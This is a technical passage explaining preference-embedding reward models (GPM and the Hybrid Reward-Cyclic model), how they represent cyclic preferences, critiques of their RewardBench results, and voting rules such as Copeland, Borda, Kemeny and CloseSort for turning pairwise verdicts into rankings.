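In the smallest version of the model, the preference embedding of response $a$ has two coordinates, $(p_a, q_a)$, which we can draw as an arrow from the centre of a plane. To compare $a$ with $b$, the model rotates $a$'s arrow 90 degrees anticlockwise, which gives $(-q_a, p_a)$. It then takes the inner product with $b$'s arrow, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results:

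$$s(a,b) = p_a q_b - q_a p_b$$

Swapping the responses gives $p_b q_a - q_b p_a$, the same number with the opposite sign. $P(a \succ b)$ and $P(b \succ a)$ therefore sum to one whatever the network has learned, and every response ties with itself.

The score also has a simple geometric meaning. If the arrows have lengths $L_a$ and $L_b$, and $b$ lies at an angle $\theta$ anticlockwise from $a$, then

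$$s(a,b) = L_a L_b \sin\theta$$

Response $a$ beats every response less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it and loses to every response less than 180 degrees clockwise from it. The score is largest when the arrows are at right angles and zero when they point in the same or opposite directions.

Larger versions have $2d$ coordinates, which form $d$ separate planes. Each plane contributes a score, and the total is a weighted sum, which Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, write as

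$$s(a,b \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{d} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(p_{a,l}\,q_{b,l} - q_{a,l}\,p_{b,l}\big)$$

apart from a sign. They reverse the direction around the circle, as Zhang and colleagues do in some of their own formulas, and this makes no difference to what the model can represent.

Two small components added to a language model produce the numbers in this formula. The embedding head computes a response's vector from the model's last hidden vector, after the model has processed the prompt and the response. The scale gate takes only the prompt as input and returns the non-negative weights $\lambda_l(x)$. Zhang and colleagues also rescale every embedding to length 1, which keeps the scores bounded and is meant to make training more stable.

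Fixing the 90-degree rotation does not make the model less expressive. Zhang and colleagues prove that any other operation that preserves length and gives a skew-symmetric score is the same rotation in a different coordinate system. The embedding head is learned, so it can make this change of coordinates.

### Bradley-Terry as a special case

If the embedding consists of the reward and the constant 1, so that $v_a = (r_a, 1)$, the score is

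$$s(a,b) = r_a \cdot 1 - 1 \cdot r_b = r_a - r_b$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model. All the arrows then end on a horizontal line at height 1.

Letting the second coordinate vary gives the two-number model of strength $u$ and consistency $v$ that Bertrand and colleagues proposed for players. Player $i$, with the vector $(v_i u_i, v_i)$, has the score $v_i v_j (u_i - u_j)$ against player $j$. One plane can therefore represent the three responses that Bradley-Terry could not fit, where the better response in each pair wins 75% of the time. Their vectors are $(0.55, 1)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-0.55, 1)$, and the better response in every pair has a score of 1.1. These preferences have no cycle because all three vectors lie in the upper half of the plane, and a cycle in one plane requires vectors that don't all fit into any half of it.

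The vector $(r_a, 1)$ does not have length 1, so the version that Zhang and colleagues train can only approximate Bradley-Terry in one plane, by placing the responses close together on the circle and using a large scale. With a scale of 20 and angles of 0, 0.05 and 0.1 radians, the score is 1.00 for each neighbouring pair and 2.00 for the outer pair, which matches the differences between rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to two decimal places.

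A second plane makes the match exact. The model can shrink all the vectors $(r_a, 1)$ by the same factor until their lengths are below 1, then use the first coordinate of the second plane to bring each full embedding to length 1. With the other coordinate set to zero for every response, the second plane adds nothing to any score. The scale of the first plane undoes the shrinking.

### Rock-paper-scissors on a circle

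If rock, scissors and paper are vectors of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, their coordinates are $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The score of rock against scissors is $1 \times 0.87 - 0 \times (-0.5)$, or 0.87, which is $\sin 120°$. Scissors is 120 degrees before paper, and paper is 120 degrees before rock, so those scores are also 0.87, and each of the three beats the next one around the circle.

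| Scale | Score of each winner | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4.33 | 0.99 |

The scale is necessary because two vectors of length 1 can't have a score above 1. Without it, the highest probability the model could give is 0.73, even when comparing a correct answer with gibberish. A scale of 5 raises this limit to 0.993.

A single constant would solve that problem, and the training loss already contains one. Zhang and colleagues divide the score by a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies it by ten, before applying the logistic function. Anyone who wants probabilities from the trained model has to do the same. Without this step, a pair that the model fitted with a probability of 0.99 would come out at 0.61, although the winner would be the same.

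The gate lets the scale differ between prompts. A question with one right answer can have a large scale, and a request for a poem can have a small one. When there are several planes, the gate can also change their relative weight. With only one plane, it multiplies all the scores for a prompt by the same number, so it can't change which response wins.

Zhang and colleagues' results on RewardBench fit this well. With unit-length vectors and Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, the gate improved accuracy by 0.3 points with one plane, 0.4 with two, 1.2 with three and 1.3 with four. With Gemma-2B, it made almost no difference with one or two planes, but added 1.2 points with three and 0.8 with four.

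A network can put a response in a cycle without seeing the responses it is compared with. The judge in the earlier example picks the more accurate response when accuracy differs by at least 2 points and the clearer one otherwise, and the three responses had accuracy scores of 7, 8 and 9. If the embedding head subtracts 7 from a response's accuracy and multiplies the result by 120 degrees, it puts the three at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and reproduces the judge's cycle, although each angle depends on one response alone. A fourth response accurate enough to beat all three would not fit into the same plane, because they would all have to lie within one half of the circle, and the three members of a cycle never do.

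### The expressiveness theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove that preference embeddings can exactly reproduce any pairwise preference scores among a finite number of responses to one prompt, as long as swapping two responses flips the sign of their score. For $K$ responses, vectors with $2K$ coordinates are enough.

The proof constructs the vectors directly, using one plane for each response. In the plane that belongs to response $l$, response $l$ itself has the coordinates $(0, 1)$, and every other response $i$ has $(\tfrac12 s(i,l),\, 0)$. When we compare $i$ with $j$, only two planes matter:

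- Plane $j$ contributes $\tfrac12 s(i,j) \times 1$.
- Plane $i$ contributes $-1 \times \tfrac12 s(j,i)$, which is also $\tfrac12 s(i,j)$.

In every other plane, both second coordinates are zero, so the contribution is zero. The total is $s(i,j)$.

This construction uses more planes than necessary. A second theorem shows that $K$ coordinates are enough when $K$ is even. It uses spectral decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into simple independent parts, to split the table into $K/2$ planes, each with a non-negative number that measures its strength. The scale gate is modeled on these numbers. Huang and colleagues state the general rule that the number of planes required is half the rank of the table, which is always even. Any table for three responses therefore fits into one plane if the vectors can have different lengths. If the vectors must have unit length, one extra plane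 can make up the difference in length, as it did for Bradley-Terry.

The theorem is correct, but the number of planes it uses grows with the number of responses, while a trained model has a fixed number. If lengths are free, four planes can represent any table for up to nine responses, but not every table for ten. A language model can generate far more than ten responses to a prompt. This may not matter much in practice, because a few planes could describe people's choices well if those choices depend on a few criteria.

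The proof also builds the vectors from scores that are already known. Each vector is essentially a list of one response's results against all the others. A trained network has to compute the vector from the response's text, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find good vectors or that they will work on new prompts. The scale gate has a similar problem, because it has to predict the strength of each plane before any response exists, while in the spectral decomposition that strength depends on the whole table of scores.

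GPM reads the two responses separately, so unlike a joint pairwise model, it can't use one to find a mistake in the other. Its expressiveness doesn't make up for this, because if it encodes a wrong answer as a right one, no comparison rule can recover the lost information.

### Earlier models with the same formula

The idea behind the score predates language models by decades. Umer and colleagues trace it to Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility. Zhang and colleagues connect the single-plane case to the disk game of David Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in which each player picks a point in a disk and the formula above determines the payoff. They also acknowledge that Balduzzi and colleagues proved results similar to the expressiveness theorem in 2018.

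The closest precursor is the blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims published in 2016 to predict the winners of matches. Each player has a blade vector for attack and a chest vector for defence. Duan and colleagues give the score of its better-performing version as

$$a_{\text{blade}} \cdot b_{\text{chest}} - b_{\text{blade}} \cdot a_{\text{chest}}$$

If each vector has one coordinate, this is the formula for a single plane, with the blade as $p$ and the chest as $q$. Each additional coordinate adds another plane. Duan and colleagues show that joining a player's blade and chest into one vector turns the score into a product with a fixed skew-symmetric matrix, which is GPM's score without the scales. In their own model, they instead learn an unrestricted matrix and subtract its transpose to make it skew-symmetric.

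GPM's main innovation is to compute each response's vector from its text, which lets it compare responses that nobody has judged. The blade-chest model and its successor learn a separate vector for each player from that player's results, so they cannot make useful predictions about a player with no results. This would make them almost useless for language models, which rarely produce the same long response twice.

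Blade and chest have an intuitive meaning, and GPM's planes may have one too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different planes could capture helpfulness, correctness or style. Umer and colleagues report that three planes trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs roughly separate helpfulness from verbosity, factual accuracy from fluency, and safety from directness.

Such labels need careful checking. Rotating all the arrows in a plane by the same angle leaves every score unchanged, so the training data can't determine what each direction in the plane represents. A more reliable test would edit one property of a response, such as its length, and measure how much its score changes in each plane. Umer and colleagues use the separate planes to train a language model, but wrong labels don't affect that training because the method doesn't use them.

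### Learning constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether GPM can learn cycles. They constructed four datasets of cycles, each using three of UltraFeedback's four criteria and containing 216 to 363 examples. Starting from Gemma-2B, they trained GPM and a Bradley-Terry model for 50 passes through the data.

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
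| instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

GPM's perfect scores show that ordinary training can find vectors that form cycles, which the theorem does not guarantee. However, the test used responses from the training data, although Zhang and colleagues describe the test pairs as different from the training pairs. The test therefore doesn't show that GPM can recognise a cycle among responses that were not in the training data.

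On a complete three-cycle, a scalar reward gets either one or two of the three pairs right. If the test pairs form such cycles, the Bradley-Terry scores of 61.6% to 62.9% mean that the model got two pairs right in about 85% to 89% of them. This is far from the random guessing that the paper's abstract describes.

How the pairs were split also affects what these scores mean. If training had covered two pairs of every cycle and the test only the third, a Bradley-Terry model that learned its training pairs would have got nearly every test pair wrong. Its actual scores suggest the pairs were split differently, so the test may have been easier for GPM than the phrase "different comparison pairs" implies.

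### RewardBench

The more practical test is whether GPM predicts ordinary preferences better. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench. Huang and colleagues later trained both kinds on a version of the same collection and tested them on RewardBench 2, which is harder and usually requires a model to pick the one correct response out of four. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

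| Test and base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM, 1 plane | 2 planes | 3 planes | 4 planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.85 | 80.33 | 80.43 | 82.29 | 81.00 |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.56 | 91.37 | 91.60 | 91.86 | 91.90 |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 55.32 | 56.40 | – | – |
| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 69.69 | – | – |

On the original RewardBench, the best GPM beat Bradley-Terry by 7.44 points with Gemma-2B and by 1.34 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The gain with Gemma-2B came mostly from the two chat categories, where accuracy rose by 12.3 points each. Accuracy rose by 5.6 points on reasoning and fell slightly on safety. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best GPM was better on both chat categories but slightly worse on safety and reasoning.

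The smaller gain is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without the scale gate, without unit length and without either, making 16 versions of GPM for each base model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the versions' average scores ranged from 90.18% to 91.90%, the headline figure. That range is wider than the gain, and three of the 16 versions scored below Bradley-Terry.

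In the same experiments, normalizing embeddings to unit length improved Llama-3.1-8B models with a scale gate at every number of planes, but made Gemma-2B models with the gate worse in three cases out of four. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' claim that unit length consistently improves such models.

The larger gain needs a different explanation, since all 16 versions with Gemma-2B beat Bradley-Terry by at least 5.3 points. Cycles can't explain it, because RewardBench has only two responses per prompt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chat involves more nuanced preferences. But a single plane provides 5.5 of the 7.4 points, and it keeps that advantage without the gate or unit length.

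The temperature is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues list 0.1 only among GPM's settings, and the Bradley-Terry loss they give has no temperature. Dividing by 0.1 makes small changes in the output head affect the predictions ten times as much. This could easily matter in a short training run with a low learning rate, so the Bradley-Terry model may have been undertrained.

When Huang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for both kinds of model, GPM's advantage disappeared. With Gemma-2B, GPM was 0.6 points behind Bradley-Terry with one plane and 0.5 points ahead with two. With Llama-3.1-8B, it was level with one plane and 0.4 points behind with two. The test also changed, so these results don't prove that the temperature caused the earlier gap, but they make it unlikely that preference embeddings are generally several points more accurate than scalar rewards trained on the same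 data.

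## Separating the ranking part from the cyclic part

GPM uses one set of vectors to represent both ranking, such as the gap between a correct answer and gibberish, and any cycles among answers of similar quality. Huang and colleagues argue that these two kinds of structure compete for the same coordinates, so they give ranking a separate output.

### Splitting a table of scores

Take any table of preference scores for $K$ responses in which swapping two responses flips the sign. Give each response a rating equal to its average score, counting the zero against itself:

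$$f(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{z} s(a,z)$$

The ranking part of the table is $f(a) - f(b)$, and the cyclic part $c(a,b)$ is whatever remains:

$$s(a,b) = \big(f(a) - f(b)\big) + c(a,b)$$

The cyclic part averages zero for every response, and no other choice of rating differences leaves a remainder with this property. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this result that also covers games with infinitely many possible players.

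Suppose $a$ beats $b$ with a score of 4, $b$ beats $c$ with a score of 1, and $c$ beats $a$ with a score of 1. The ratings are then 1 for $a$, 0 for $c$ and −1 for $b$.

| Pair | Score | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $b$ over $c$ | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| $c$ over $a$ | 1 | −1 | 2 |

With three responses, the cyclic part is the same for every pair around the loop, but it can vary much more in larger tables. Singh and Davidov calculate that the 45 scores among ten responses split into 9 free numbers for the ranking part and 36 for the cyclic part.

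The name "cyclic part" is a little misleading, because it measures how far the scores are from additive, and a table can have non-additive scores without containing a cycle. In the earlier example, the better response wins 75% of the time in all three pairs, so every score is 1.10. The ratings are 0.73, 0 and −0.73, which leaves a cyclic part of 0.37 around the loop even though the order is consistent.

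Like average win rates, the ratings depend on which responses are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues add a second copy of scissors to rock-paper-scissors. If every win scores 1, this raises rock's rating from 0 to 0.25 and lowers paper's to −0.25.

The ranking part also doesn't always agree with a fitted Bradley-Terry model. Suppose $c$ beats $a$ 70% of the time and $b$ 80% of the time, while $a$ beats $b$ 99.9% of the time. The ranking part puts $a$ first with a rating of 2.02, ahead of $c$ with 0.74, because a probability of 99.9% becomes a score of 6.9. Bradley-Terry ranks by average win rate, so it puts $c$ first, with 75% against 65% for $a$. Okahara and colleagues explain that the two can differ because the split applies to the scores themselves, whereas Bradley-Terry is fitted after the logistic function has turned scores into probabilities. In this example, most people would probably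 prefer the Bradley-Terry ranking, since $c$ beats both $a$ and $b$.

### A response that beats a whole cycle

In a single plane, the members of a cycle never all lie in one half of the circle, so no response can beat all of them or lose to all of them. A one-plane model that has learned a cycle among three good answers therefore can't also place a blank answer below all three.

Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove in *A Theory of Tournament Representations* that a pattern of wins and losses fits in one plane if and only if, for every response, there is no cycle among the responses it beats and none among the responses that beat it.

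The proof uses the fact that reversing a response's arrow reverses all of that response's results. If three arrows represent the ranking $a$, $b$, $c$, reversing $b$'s arrow gives a cycle in which $b$ beats $a$, $a$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $b$. Every pattern that fits in one plane can be made from an ordinary ranking by reversing arrows.

Rajkumar and colleagues also examined 114 real sets of pairwise results, covering subjects such as election candidates, sushi and cars, with 5 to 23 options in each. For 76 of them, one plane was enough to reproduce the winner of every pair. That count includes any sets with an ordinary ranking, so it doesn't show how many contained cycles. Matching the winners is also easier than matching the probabilities.

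Adding a second plane lets the model represent a dominant response, one that beats every member of the cycle. Huang and colleagues space the members evenly around the first plane and give them all the same vector, $(1, 0)$, in the second. The dominant response has $(0, 0)$ in the first plane and $(0, -1)$ in the second. The members tie with one another in the second plane, so their cycle is unaffected, and the dominant response scores 1 against each of them. This works for a cycle of any length.

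### Whether larger embeddings run out of room

Huang and colleagues go on to claim that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle leaves no room for a dominant response. Their proof spaces the members of a cycle evenly around a circle and gives each member the same coordinates in all $d$ planes. If a new response has coordinates $(X_m, Y_m)$ in plane $m$, its score against the member at angle $\theta$ is

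$$\Big(\sum_m X_m\Big)\sin\theta - \Big(\sum_m Y_m\Big)\cos\theta$$

This averages zero around the circle, so the new response can't beat every member.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim, because it rules out only the embedding that copies the circle into every plane. A single circle of vectors with length $\sqrt{d}$ gives the same scores among the members, $d\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$, and leaves the other planes free. Huang and colleagues' own two-plane construction can then add a dominant response.

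The claim is still true for some more complex patterns. Suppose five responses form a ring in which each beats the next with a score of 1 and ties with the two that aren't its neighbours. Balduzzi and colleagues show that such a ring with $n$ members has dimension $n - 1$ when $n$ is odd, so this one needs exactly four dimensions.

We can show that it leaves no room for a dominant response in three steps:

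1. Any five vectors in four dimensions have weights $c_1, \dots, c_5$, not all zero, for which the weighted vectors add up to zero. Each member's scores against the five, with the same weights, must then add up to zero too.
2. Member $i$ scores 1 against the next member, −1 against the previous one and 0 against the rest, so those two neighbours must have equal weights. Moving two places at a time around a ring of five reaches every member, so all five weights are equal and the vectors themselves add up to zero.
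3. The scores of any new response against the five therefore also add up to zero, and it can't beat them all.

The same argument works for a ring of $2d + 1$ responses in $2d$ dimensions, which proves the claim if the model must reproduce the exact scores. But the proof depends on the ties. If only the results between neighbours matter, the ring fits on one circle and a second plane has room for a dominant response.

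Rajkumar and colleagues give an example without ties that depends only on which response beats which. It has 11 responses. Each beats five others, and for any two of them, exactly two responses lose to both. The researchers prove, by eliminating the possible cases, that four dimensions can't represent this pattern once a twelfth response that beats all 11 is added. They suspect that a similar pattern of seven responses would be enough.

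Such balanced patterns are unlikely among real responses. The single-plane restriction is the one that matters for preference models, and adding a second plane removes it for simple cycles.

### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

Huang and colleagues' Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds a scalar reward to GPM's score:

$$s(a,b \mid x) = r(x,a) - r(x,b) + s_{\text{emb}}(a,b \mid x)$$

A single language model supplies the hidden vectors for both parts. The embedding head and the scale gate work as they do in GPM. A new scalar head computes the reward and clips it to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so that very large values can't destabilise training.

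For a winner $w$ and a loser $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(C_1\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big) + C_2\, s_{\text{emb}}(w,l \mid x)\Big)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed weights. As in their other models, Huang and colleagues also divide the score by a temperature of 0.1. Ranking a set of responses still takes one pass per response.

A dominant response can now win through its reward if its lead in reward outweighs the embedding score. Huang and colleagues say that a large enough reward will always achieve this. In the model they train, however, clipping limits the lead to $2\delta$, so winning this way also depends on the gate keeping the embedding score small enough.

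HRC is a GPM with a constraint. The reward takes up one plane, with the vector $(r, 1)$, and the cyclic part uses the others. HRC with one cyclic plane is therefore a two-plane GPM in which one of the four coordinates is constant and vector lengths can vary. Huang and colleagues write its size as "2+1", which leaves out the constant. It is fairer to compare HRC with a four-coordinate GPM, which is at least as expressive. HRC may still have the advantage of a better starting assumption, because it can learn an ordinary ranking through a single number without first arranging vectors around a circle.

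They tested this on cycles built from UltraFeedback by switching criteria, as Zhang and colleagues had done, and added a fourth response that was better than the other three on every criterion used. The models first learned that the fourth response wins, which raised accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster than a GPM with four coordinates and reached a higher final accuracy. A GPM with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. The GPM with four coordinates can represent the whole pattern, so its lower accuracy is due to difficulty in training. This supports the case for a separate reward, at least on artificial data.

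### Results on RewardBench

Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the Skywork pairs with the same settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B | RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench, Gemma-2B | RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 | 79.76 | 90.46 |
| GPM, 1 plane | 55.32 | 70.08 | 80.99 | 91.14 |
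| GPM, 2 planes | 56.40 | 69.69 | 80.79 | 91.08 |
| HRC, reward and 1 plane | 57.63 | 70.95 | 82.20 | 91.84 |
| HRC, reward and 2 planes | 57.12 | 70.67 | 81.78 | 91.99 |

Both versions of HRC beat every other model in all four columns, but the margins are small. On RewardBench 2, the better version leads the best alternative by 1.23 points with Gemma-2B and by 0.85 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The published percentages are consistent with categories of 102 to 495 prompts, which would give each average a standard error of roughly 1.2 or 1.3 points. The models answered the same prompts, so the differences between them probably have smaller standard errors. Huang and colleagues report only one score per model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

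They highlight the Ties category, where a prompt has several correct answers and a model should prefer all of them to the wrong ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, HRC scored 74.51%, against 73.53% for both Bradley-Terry and the best GPM. If the category has 102 prompts, as every published score suggests, HRC's lead is one prompt, as is its lead over the best GPM with Gemma-2B.

Cyclic preferences can't explain HRC's gains on RewardBench 2. The test measures whether a model places correct responses above incorrect ones, and a scalar reward could do that for every prompt. If the gains are real, they come from learning an ordinary ranking more accurately. Researchers could check this by switching off the embedding score after training and testing the reward alone.

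Huang and colleagues also removed the gate, the clipping and the unit-length rule, one at a time, from each of the four HRC models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell in nine cases and rose in three. With Gemma-2B and one plane, removing the gate lowered accuracy by 1.14 points, almost all of HRC's lead over GPM. With Llama-3.1-8B and two planes, removing the gate raised accuracy by 0.37 points, and removing the unit-length rule raised it by 0.58 points to 71.25%, higher than any complete HRC model.

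The individual components therefore have no consistent effect. Combining a reward with an embedding has a more consistent one, since 15 of the 16 versions, including the incomplete ones, beat the best alternative with the same base model. The versions share training data and test prompts, so this is weaker evidence than 15 independent successes, but it makes pure luck a less likely explanation.

The scores on the original RewardBench also support the suspicion that Zhang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry model was undertrained. With Gemma-2B, it scored 74.85%, while Huang and colleagues' model scored 79.76% with a temperature of 0.1. GPM's scores in the two papers differed by no more than 0.7 points, whether it used one plane or two. However, the training setups may differ in other ways.

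### A ranking inside the embedding score

HRC's embedding score is purely cyclic only if it averages zero for every response. This holds when the embeddings average to the zero vector. Huang and colleagues expected that to happen if the unit-length vectors spread evenly in all directions. When they checked the one-plane HRC trained from Gemma-2B, the average was about $(0.13, -0.51)$, which has a length of 0.53. The length would be 0 for an even spread and 1 if all the vectors were identical.

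A little algebra shows what follows. If $m$ is the average vector and $u_a = v_a - m$ is what remains of $a$'s vector, then

$$s_{\text{emb}}(v_a, v_b) = g(a) - g(b) + s_{\text{emb}}(u_a, u_b), \qquad g(a) = s_{\text{emb}}(v_a, m)$$

The function $g$ is a second rating, hidden in the embedding score. Before the gate's scaling, it can range from −0.53 to 0.53.

This doesn't affect HRC's predictions, because the loss depends only on the total score. But it means that the scalar reward is not the whole ranking part, and that a large embedding score is not evidence of cyclic preferences. This complicates Huang and colleagues' method for training language models, which changes the weights of the two parts over time.

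The ranking and cyclic parts are easy to separate after training by subtracting $m$ from every vector and adding $g$ to the reward, accounting for the weights $C_1$ and $C_2$. This leaves every preference score unchanged. The average has to come from responses to the same prompt, because embeddings that average zero over a whole dataset can still cluster on individual prompts.

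## From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

A pairwise model gives a probability for every pair of responses, but a developer usually wants the best response or an order from best to worst. The common ranking rules all agree if the preference scores are additive. Otherwise, the ranking can depend on how much weight a rule gives a narrow win and how it handles cycles.

The table below gives the probability that the response in each row beats the response in each column. The last column gives the sum of each row's preference scores, which are the log-odds of these probabilities.

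| | A | B | C | D | Wins | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 | 5.69 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.60 | 1 | −2.74 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | – | 1 | −3.15 |

Every response loses to at least one other. In one cycle, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. In a second, A beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend the classical coefficient of consistency, which is one minus the ratio of cyclic triples to the maximum possible number. They argue that a ranking depends more on the rule when there are more cycles to resolve. The four responses here have two cyclic triples, the maximum, so the coefficient is 0, its worst value. The coefficient ignores margins, so if D's chance of beating A fell from 0.55 to 0.49, both cycles would disappear and the coefficient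 would rise to 1.

A high coefficient doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. When Pokharel and colleagues had three language models prioritise people for housing and emergency care, Llama's verdicts were the most consistent, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

### Counting wins or adding scores

Copeland's rule ranks responses by wins minus losses. A and B tie for first, and C and D tie for last. PairRanker's MaxWins is nearly the same rule, but it counts the two orders of each pair separately. If swapping the responses changes the verdict, each response gets one win.

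PairRanker's default rule, MaxLogits, adds up the model's confidence in a response against every rival, again in both orders. In the example, this gives B a large lead over A, because each of B's wins at 0.95 adds 2.94 and each of A's wins at 0.55 adds only 0.20. Unlike counting wins, which treats them as equal, adding scores lets a lopsided win over a poor response make up for a narrow loss to a good one.

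Borda's rule adds probabilities instead of scores. The totals are 2.35 for B, 1.55 for A, 1.10 for C and 1.00 for D, the same order as MaxLogits gives. Summed scores always give the same order as the ranking part of the table, so they can disagree with Borda totals when some probabilities are extreme.

An embedding model such as GPM can calculate a response's total score against all the others without comparing every pair. Its score is linear in each vector, so the total equals the response's score against the sum of the others' vectors.

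### Fitting Bradley-Terry ratings

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the whole table gives ratings of 0.98 for B, 0.04 for A, −0.45 for C and −0.57 for D. The order matches Borda's, as it always does for a complete table, but the ratings imply that B has a 72% chance of beating A, while the table gives 45%.

Fitted ratings also work when some pairs are missing. They give a response credit for having faced only strong rivals, which a simple total would not do.

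The ratings depend on whether the fit uses probabilities or verdicts. If a developer first rounds every probability to a win or a loss, A and B each have two wins and get equal ratings. Bradley-Terry then ranks a complete table in the same order as Copeland's rule. *Joint Consistency* (2026) notes that Elo ratings updated one comparison at a time also depend on the order of the comparisons.

### Contradicting as few verdicts as possible

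Another approach, Slater's rule, picks the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The order A, B, C, D contradicts only D's win over A. No order can do better, because every order contradicts at least one verdict in a cycle.

A weighted version, based on the Kemeny rule from voting theory, adds up the preference scores of the verdicts each order contradicts and picks the order with the lowest total. A, B, C, D is still the best order, with a total of 0.20. The best orders that start with B total 0.40. So this rule puts A first even though it uses margins. B's large wins over C and D don't help B overtake A, because the order A, B, C, D already agrees with them.

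The weighted and unweighted rules can also disagree. *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) gives an example with four items. One order contradicts a single verdict with a score of 25, and another contradicts two verdicts with scores of 5 and 6. Slater's rule chooses the first order and the weighted rule chooses the second.

Liu and colleagues interpret the weighted rule as maximum likelihood. If each probability is the chance that one item belongs above another, and the pairs are independent, the likelihood of an order is the product of the probabilities for its pairs. In the four-response example, A, B, C, D is 1.22 times as likely as B, A, C, D, because the two orders differ only in how they rank A and B, and A has a 0.55 probability of belonging above B, against 0.45 for the reverse.

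This interpretation doesn't always suit a preference function. A probability of 0.55 might mean that a judge is unsure which response is better, in which case there may be a true order to recover. It might instead mean that 55% of people prefer A, and then a cycle can accurately describe what people want. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses cycles to identify unreliable verdicts. It assumes that a true ranking exists and that most cycles come from measurement error, though it acknowledges that some are genuine.

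Ranked Pairs, a related voting rule, accepts verdicts from the strongest to the weakest and discards any that would complete a cycle. *p-orderings* (2025) shows that Ranked Pairs belongs to the same family of rules as Slater's and Kemeny's. In the example, Ranked Pairs first accepts B over C, B over D and C over D. The other three verdicts are tied at 0.55, so A's rank depends on the order in which they are considered. A finishes last if D over A comes first, and first otherwise.

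### Finding the best order

Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every large table. This rarely matters for a handful of responses. Four responses have only 24 possible orders, and Liu and colleagues found the exact best order of 18 items in 0.44 seconds.

They also give a much faster method, CloseSort, for tables that fit in one plane of an embedding model:

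1. Add up all the response vectors and reverse the direction of the total.
2. List the responses anticlockwise, starting from that reversed direction.

If rock, scissors and paper are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and rock's vector is twice as long as the others, the total points towards rock. The list therefore starts at 180 degrees and runs paper, rock, scissors. This order contradicts only scissors' win over paper, which has a score of 0.87, while the other two wins each have a score of 1.73. If all three vectors had the same length, the total would be zero and there would be no reason to start the list at one response rather than another.

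CloseSort sorts Bradley-Terry vectors of the form $(r, 1)$ by reward. It is exact only for a table that fits in one plane. For other tables, Liu and colleagues first find the closest table that fits in one plane, and the resulting order may not be the best one for the original table.

### Scoring against a reference response

Some training methods need one number per response. An easy way to get that number from a pairwise model is to compare every response with the same reference and use the preference score as a reward. PairRM's software has a function for this. Jiang and colleagues set it to use the longest candidate as the reference by default, but developers can choose another candidate or supply their own text.

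If scores are additive, the choice of reference only adds a constant to every reward. In the four-response example, it changes the winner:

| Reference | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | D, A, then B and C tied |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | −2.94 | −2.94 | A, B, then C and D tied |
| C | 0.20 | 2.94 | 0 | −0.41 | B, A, C, D |
| D | −0.20 | 2.94 | 0.41 | 0 | B, C, D, A |

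Each column adds up to that response's summed score, so MaxLogits is equivalent to using every response as a reference in turn.

Evaluations of language models have the same problem when they compare every model with one baseline. Xu and colleagues found that rankings from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts changed with the baseline, although the average win rates between models contained no cycles. Non-additive scores alone can cause this. When the team compared all 20 models with one another and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the judge's probabilities, Kendall's correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. This means 13 of the 190 pairs were in the wrong order instead of 17.

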